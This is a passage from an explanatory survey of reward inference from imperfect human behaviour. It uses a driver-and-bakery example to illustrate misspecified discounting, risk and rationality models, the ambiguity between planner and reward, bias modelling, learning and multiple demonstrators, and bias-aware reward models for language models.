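The bakery example violates the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. With a constant discount factor γ, looking at the same choice from further away multiplies the values of the pleasure and the spoiled dinner by the same number, so the better option doesn't change. No value of γ can make the driver plan to drive past and then usually stop. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and less steep over long ones, permits such reversals. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount this way.

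False beliefs cause similar errors. If the driver sets out for a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes she knows will infer that she likes the drive or the empty building.

The usual models also assume that people care only about average reward. The railway crossing, with its even odds of +3 and −3, has the same average reward as the bridge. Suppose a driver dislikes the uncertainty, which lowers the crossing's value to her by 2. At β = 1, she takes the bridge 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that she cares only about averages must conclude that she dislikes something else about the crossing, perhaps the noise. If the barrier then stays up permanently, he predicts that she will take the crossing 73% of the time. She actually takes it 95% of the time, because the uncertainty is gone.

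In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) point out that methods based on expected returns can miss differences in variance and in extreme outcomes. Their method compares whole distributions of returns, searching for rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. It still assumes an attitude to risk, because they train the learner's policy with a risk measure chosen in advance. In most experiments, this measure focuses on the worst 5% of returns.

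Finally, β may not be constant. Suppose a driver is alert in the morning, with β = 2, and tired in the evening, with β = 0.5. Her reward for the better of two roads is higher by 1 in the morning and by 2 in the evening. She takes the better road 88% of the time in the morning and 73% in the evening. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers reward differences of 2 in the morning and 1 in the evening, so he wrongly concludes that the choice matters more to her in the morning.

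### How much misspecification the models tolerate

Since no simple model will describe people exactly, it is important to know which departures from the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate studied this in 2022 for an observer with unlimited data, who finds a reward r_H for which his model predicts exactly the observed policy. They used two standards for comparing r_H with the true reward r:

- **Same optimal policies.** A policy is optimal for r_H exactly when it is optimal for r.
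- **Same ordering of policies.** For any two policies, the one with the higher expected return under r_H also has the higher expected return under r.

The second standard is stricter. They prove that two reward functions on states and actions meet it exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

Let f be the observer's model of how the person turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the rule the person actually follows. The model is robust to g if r_H and r meet the chosen standard whenever f(r_H) = g(r).

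Under the first standard, the Q\* model tolerates every rule that gives each action a positive probability and satisfies

argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a)

in every state, where argmax means the set of actions with the highest value. It tolerates no other rule. In other words, the person may err in any pattern as long as her most frequent choices are the best ones. The observer takes her most frequent choice in each state to be her best option, so if it really is the best option, he gets the optimal policies right. The driver at the bakery fails this condition because she usually makes the worse choice.

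For the driver who is tired in the evening, the observer meets the first standard. She takes the better road more often at both times of day, so he infers the right optimal policy. But he fails the second standard, because he ranks a policy of taking the worse road only in the evening above one of taking it only in the morning, although the evening error loses her twice as much reward.

Under the second standard, the Q\* and causal-entropy models tolerate a wrong β and no other misspecification. As long as β is the same for every choice, getting it wrong only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also show that a model of perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification under either standard. They found no intuitive description of what the causal-entropy model tolerates under the first standard.

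Assuming the wrong discount factor can change how the inferred rewards rank a person's options, not just the scale of those rewards. Suppose one road gives a driver a reward x at once and another gives her y one step later. Her rewards are x = 3 and y = 5 and her discount factor is 0.5, so she values the first road more by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 learns only that x − 0.9y = 0.5. The rewards x = −4 and y = −5 fit this equation, but they rank the roads in the opposite order from her true rewards, whether the discount factor is 0.5 or 0.9.

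| Discount factor used for planning | Better road under the true rewards | Better road under the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Second (4.5 against 3) | First (−4 against −4.5) |
| 0.5 | First (3 against 2.5) | Second (−2.5 against −4) |

The same arithmetic applies to a wrong transition model if 0.5 and 0.9 are instead the probabilities that the driver and the observer assign to receiving y on the second road. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every plausible choice model has this problem. The only exceptions are models in which behaviour depends on features of the reward that don't affect how policies rank and, for the discount factor, environments where actions don't affect the next state.

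These theorems require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect similar policies if the two discount factors are close, but this is not certain when the possible rewards have no limits. In the example, x = −89.5 and y = −100 also fit, and they reverse the preferred road if the true discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9. A short list of features or a penalty on large rewards would rule out such values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the observer can restrict the possible rewards.

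The size of an error in the inferred reward also depends on how often the person takes each action. Overestimating an action's probability by one percentage point changes the inferred difference in value by 0.04 if the true probability is 50%, but by 2.4 if it is 0.1%. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in a model of behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses them. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that improving the model improves the inferred reward.

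### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

An observer might try to avoid misspecification by inferring the person's biases along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), so any planner and reward that together produce this policy fit the data perfectly.

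For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner may return the same policy whatever the reward. For example, if a driver stops at the bakery every evening, some planner produces that behavior even from a reward for avoiding the bakery.

| Planner | Reward for stopping | What she would want a self-driving car to do |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | Positive | Stop |
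| Gives later rewards half weight | Negative | Drive past |
| Always picks the worst option | Negative | Drive past |
| Stops whatever the reward | Anything | Unknown |

Observing behaviour under the same reward in several environments helped identify the reward when the choice model was known, but it may not help when the model is unknown, because the planner can specify different behaviour for each environment.

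The possible harm is also large. Suppose a car can stop or drive past, and one option has a reward of +1 and the other −1, but the car has no information about which is better. If it stops with probability q, its average loss is 2(1 − q) when stopping is better and 2q when driving past is better. At least one of these is 1 or more, which is half the maximum loss of 2. More generally, for any policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this general result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

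Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. Applying a planner to a reward gives a policy, so the shortest description of a planner and reward that produce the policy cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.

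But some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy itself. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both parts of the second, with a planner that minimises immediate reward and a reward that penalises whatever the person does. A realistic account of the person's biases and goals must specify which of her habits are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer than these pairs.

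Reversing the signs also works for a realistic pair. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new pair fits equally well and takes only a few more symbols to describe, but it reverses all of the person's inferred preferences.

### Is the simplicity argument too strong?

Critics can accept that the absurd pairs are short but deny that the realistic pair is longer. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program that produces their behaviour may work by representing those goals and imperfections. The realistic pair would then be the shortest, however complicated people are. The absurd pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write out the policy would be to run the realistic pair first.

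The argument also seems to apply to physics. Any history of the universe follows from empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event. Together, these are hardly longer than the shortest description of the history, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity doesn't help identify the laws of nature.

The analogy has limits. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any pair that generates them, and so can an observer who only wants to predict a driver's route. The split between planner and reward matters for helping the driver do better than she does now. It is also less clear that people contain a separate reward than that the universe has laws. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have many parts, and deciding which to respect and which to correct would still be a question of values.

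Even if the realistic pair is the shortest, it may not be probable enough to rely on. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit of length. If reversing both signs takes three extra bits, the reversed pair is one eighth as probable as the original. Counting only these two pairs, a car that acted on the more probable one would have an 11% chance of doing the opposite of what the driver wanted.

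Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which the observer cannot get from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share many such assumptions. If the driver says the next morning that she wishes she had not stopped, most listeners would count this as evidence about her reward. But her remark is also behaviour, so treating it as evidence requires assuming that she means it and that her view in the morning should count.

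The result therefore rules out inferring rewards from biased people only if we don't decide in advance what counts as a mistake.

### Modelling a known bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made such a decision in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the paper uses Bayesian inference to infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. They also cite it for the finding that repeated suboptimal actions mislead a model that assumes only random noise.

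A second kind of choice shows how this can work in the bakery example. Suppose the driver can also order at noon for delivery in the evening, with the same pleasure and the same spoiled dinner. Both are now in the future, so ordering looks worth −1 to her, and at β = 2 she orders on 12% of days. Let a be the pleasure, c the harm to her dinner and h the weight she gives to later rewards. Her choices at the bakery and at noon give

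a − hc = 0.5 and h(a − c) = −1

If the observer knows from evenings without a dinner to spoil that a = 3, the only solution is h = 0.5 and c = 5. This gives him the correct reward for stopping, −2. But he has assumed that her tastes are the same at noon and in the evening. If she is hungrier in the evening, she might have no bias at all and still produce the same data.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that people search only a limited way ahead, act on an incomplete plan and then plan again. Under this assumption, a driver who turns into a dead end may have been heading for a place beyond it. If a model instead assumed that she foresaw the dead end, the turn would be evidence against that destination.

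An observer can try to learn the bias instead of specifying it, an idea Shah and colleagues explored in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). The observer can learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known and then use it to infer rewards elsewhere, or assume that the planner is close to the softmax formula. Both approaches make the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. For the driver, one could measure how she trades money now against money later and assume that she treats bread and dinner in the same way. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps faces significant practical difficulties.

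A bias can be useful if the observer understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied many models from behavioural psychology in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021). According to Skalse and Abate, they found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors. Horter and colleagues cite the same work as showing that modelling a person's irrationality can lead to better inference than observing a perfectly rational person.

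The bakery example shows why this is possible. Suppose the pleasure of stopping is 3, and the observer thinks the harm to dinner is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8. A perfectly rational driver orders at noon and stops in the evening only if the harm is 2, so the observer can't distinguish a harm of 4 from a harm of 8 by watching her choices. If her choices had no noise, the present-biased driver would behave as follows.

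| Harm to dinner | Orders at noon | Stops in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No |

We can infer the harm exactly from her two decisions together. An observer who didn't know about her bias would have to treat the middle row as a contradiction or an accident.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some systematic errors disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who must learn her own rewards by acting, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not the rewards she receives.

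The first assumption is only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that she most prefers whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss exceeds hers by at most 1 in a task with a single repeated choice. But he may learn nothing else about her preferences. If she takes the same road every day, the other roads could be equally good or much worse, and he cannot find out which by any method.

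Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that she chooses by the softmax formula with a known β, using estimates of her rewards that become more accurate over time. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and infers the rewards from the logarithms of the frequencies. His average error also shrinks towards zero if her total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices and she keeps taking every action with some minimum frequency.

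Suppose a newcomer to town takes each of two roads half the time for her first 20 trips, then takes the better road 73% of the time. At β = 1, the true difference in value is 1. On average, the observer's estimate is about 0.78 after 100 trips and 0.98 after 1,000, because the early trips become a smaller share of the total. The driver at the bakery never improves, so the guarantee does not apply to her.

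Mistakes are informative here, as they are with a known bias, so a learner who eventually always chooses the best action reveals less about her preferences than one who keeps making occasional softmax errors. These results are theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture two of the error bounds for the softmax learner. They also point out that even this learner is unrealistic, because she eventually knows the exact value of every action.

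### Several imperfect demonstrators

People may also make different mistakes, in which case each can fill in what the others don't know. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't assume any formula for how people choose. They assume instead that demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return by at most εₖ. The observer keeps every reward r that satisfies

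(highest possible return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ

for all demonstrators. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards approach those for which the truly optimal policy is optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy, or if the demonstrators between them rule out enough wrong rewards. In the second case, none of them has to be close to optimal.

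Suppose two drivers cross a city with one shortcut in the north and one in the south, each worth 1. The first driver knows only the northern shortcut and the second only the southern one. Together, they take each shortcut half the time, so an observer who assumes softmax choice infers that the shortcuts are worth nothing. Kim and colleagues would start from a limit on each driver's loss, which is at most 1 here, and conclude that neither shortcut can be worth more than 1.

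This still allows both shortcuts to be worth nothing. The method then takes a policy known to be worse than the demonstrators', such as that of a driver who knows no shortcuts, and selects the remaining reward under which the demonstrators do best compared with that policy. Both shortcuts then get their correct value of 1. The improvement over the softmax observer therefore depends on also knowing how bad the demonstrators are and which policy is worse than theirs.

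Kim and colleagues simulated a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. They compared their method with a maximum-entropy method by measuring how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the inferred reward. A shortfall of zero is ideal. The table shows averages over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one shortcut | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
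| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

They also trained a language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool. The model trained with reward sets ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a model that scores all answers equally.

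The simulations suit the method because the demonstrators' gaps in knowledge hardly overlap. Maximum entropy treats the most common behaviour as the most valuable, so if every driver in town stops at the bakery by mistake, observing more drivers will not reveal the error. The observer also needs the limits εₖ, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge are often unknown in practice. Setting one too low may exclude the true reward. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance.

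### Biased judgements of language models' answers

Reward models for language models learn from many annotators, who may share the same bias. Horter and colleagues, who vary β from one comparison to the next, use the formula

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice is biased, θ is the threshold at which β equals one half, and k sets how quickly β falls around that threshold.

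Their larger test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer in different proportions. Before training, the main model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Ratio of biased to sound preferences | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

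Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1. This fits the theory, because if most annotators prefer the biased answer, it scores higher under any constant β.

The improvement depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. It picked out the more biased of two answers 82% of the time overall. Compared with a fixed β, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the model's accuracy was above 85%, and by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

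Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judging model's judgements, though they did not train the model on correct answers. They also chose k and θ to separate sound preferences from biased ones. The labels are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They are uncontroversial when a question has a right answer, such as whether a woman can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Horter and colleagues warn that the method risks paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer. That risk is greater for choices like stopping at the bakery, where there is no correct answer to check against.
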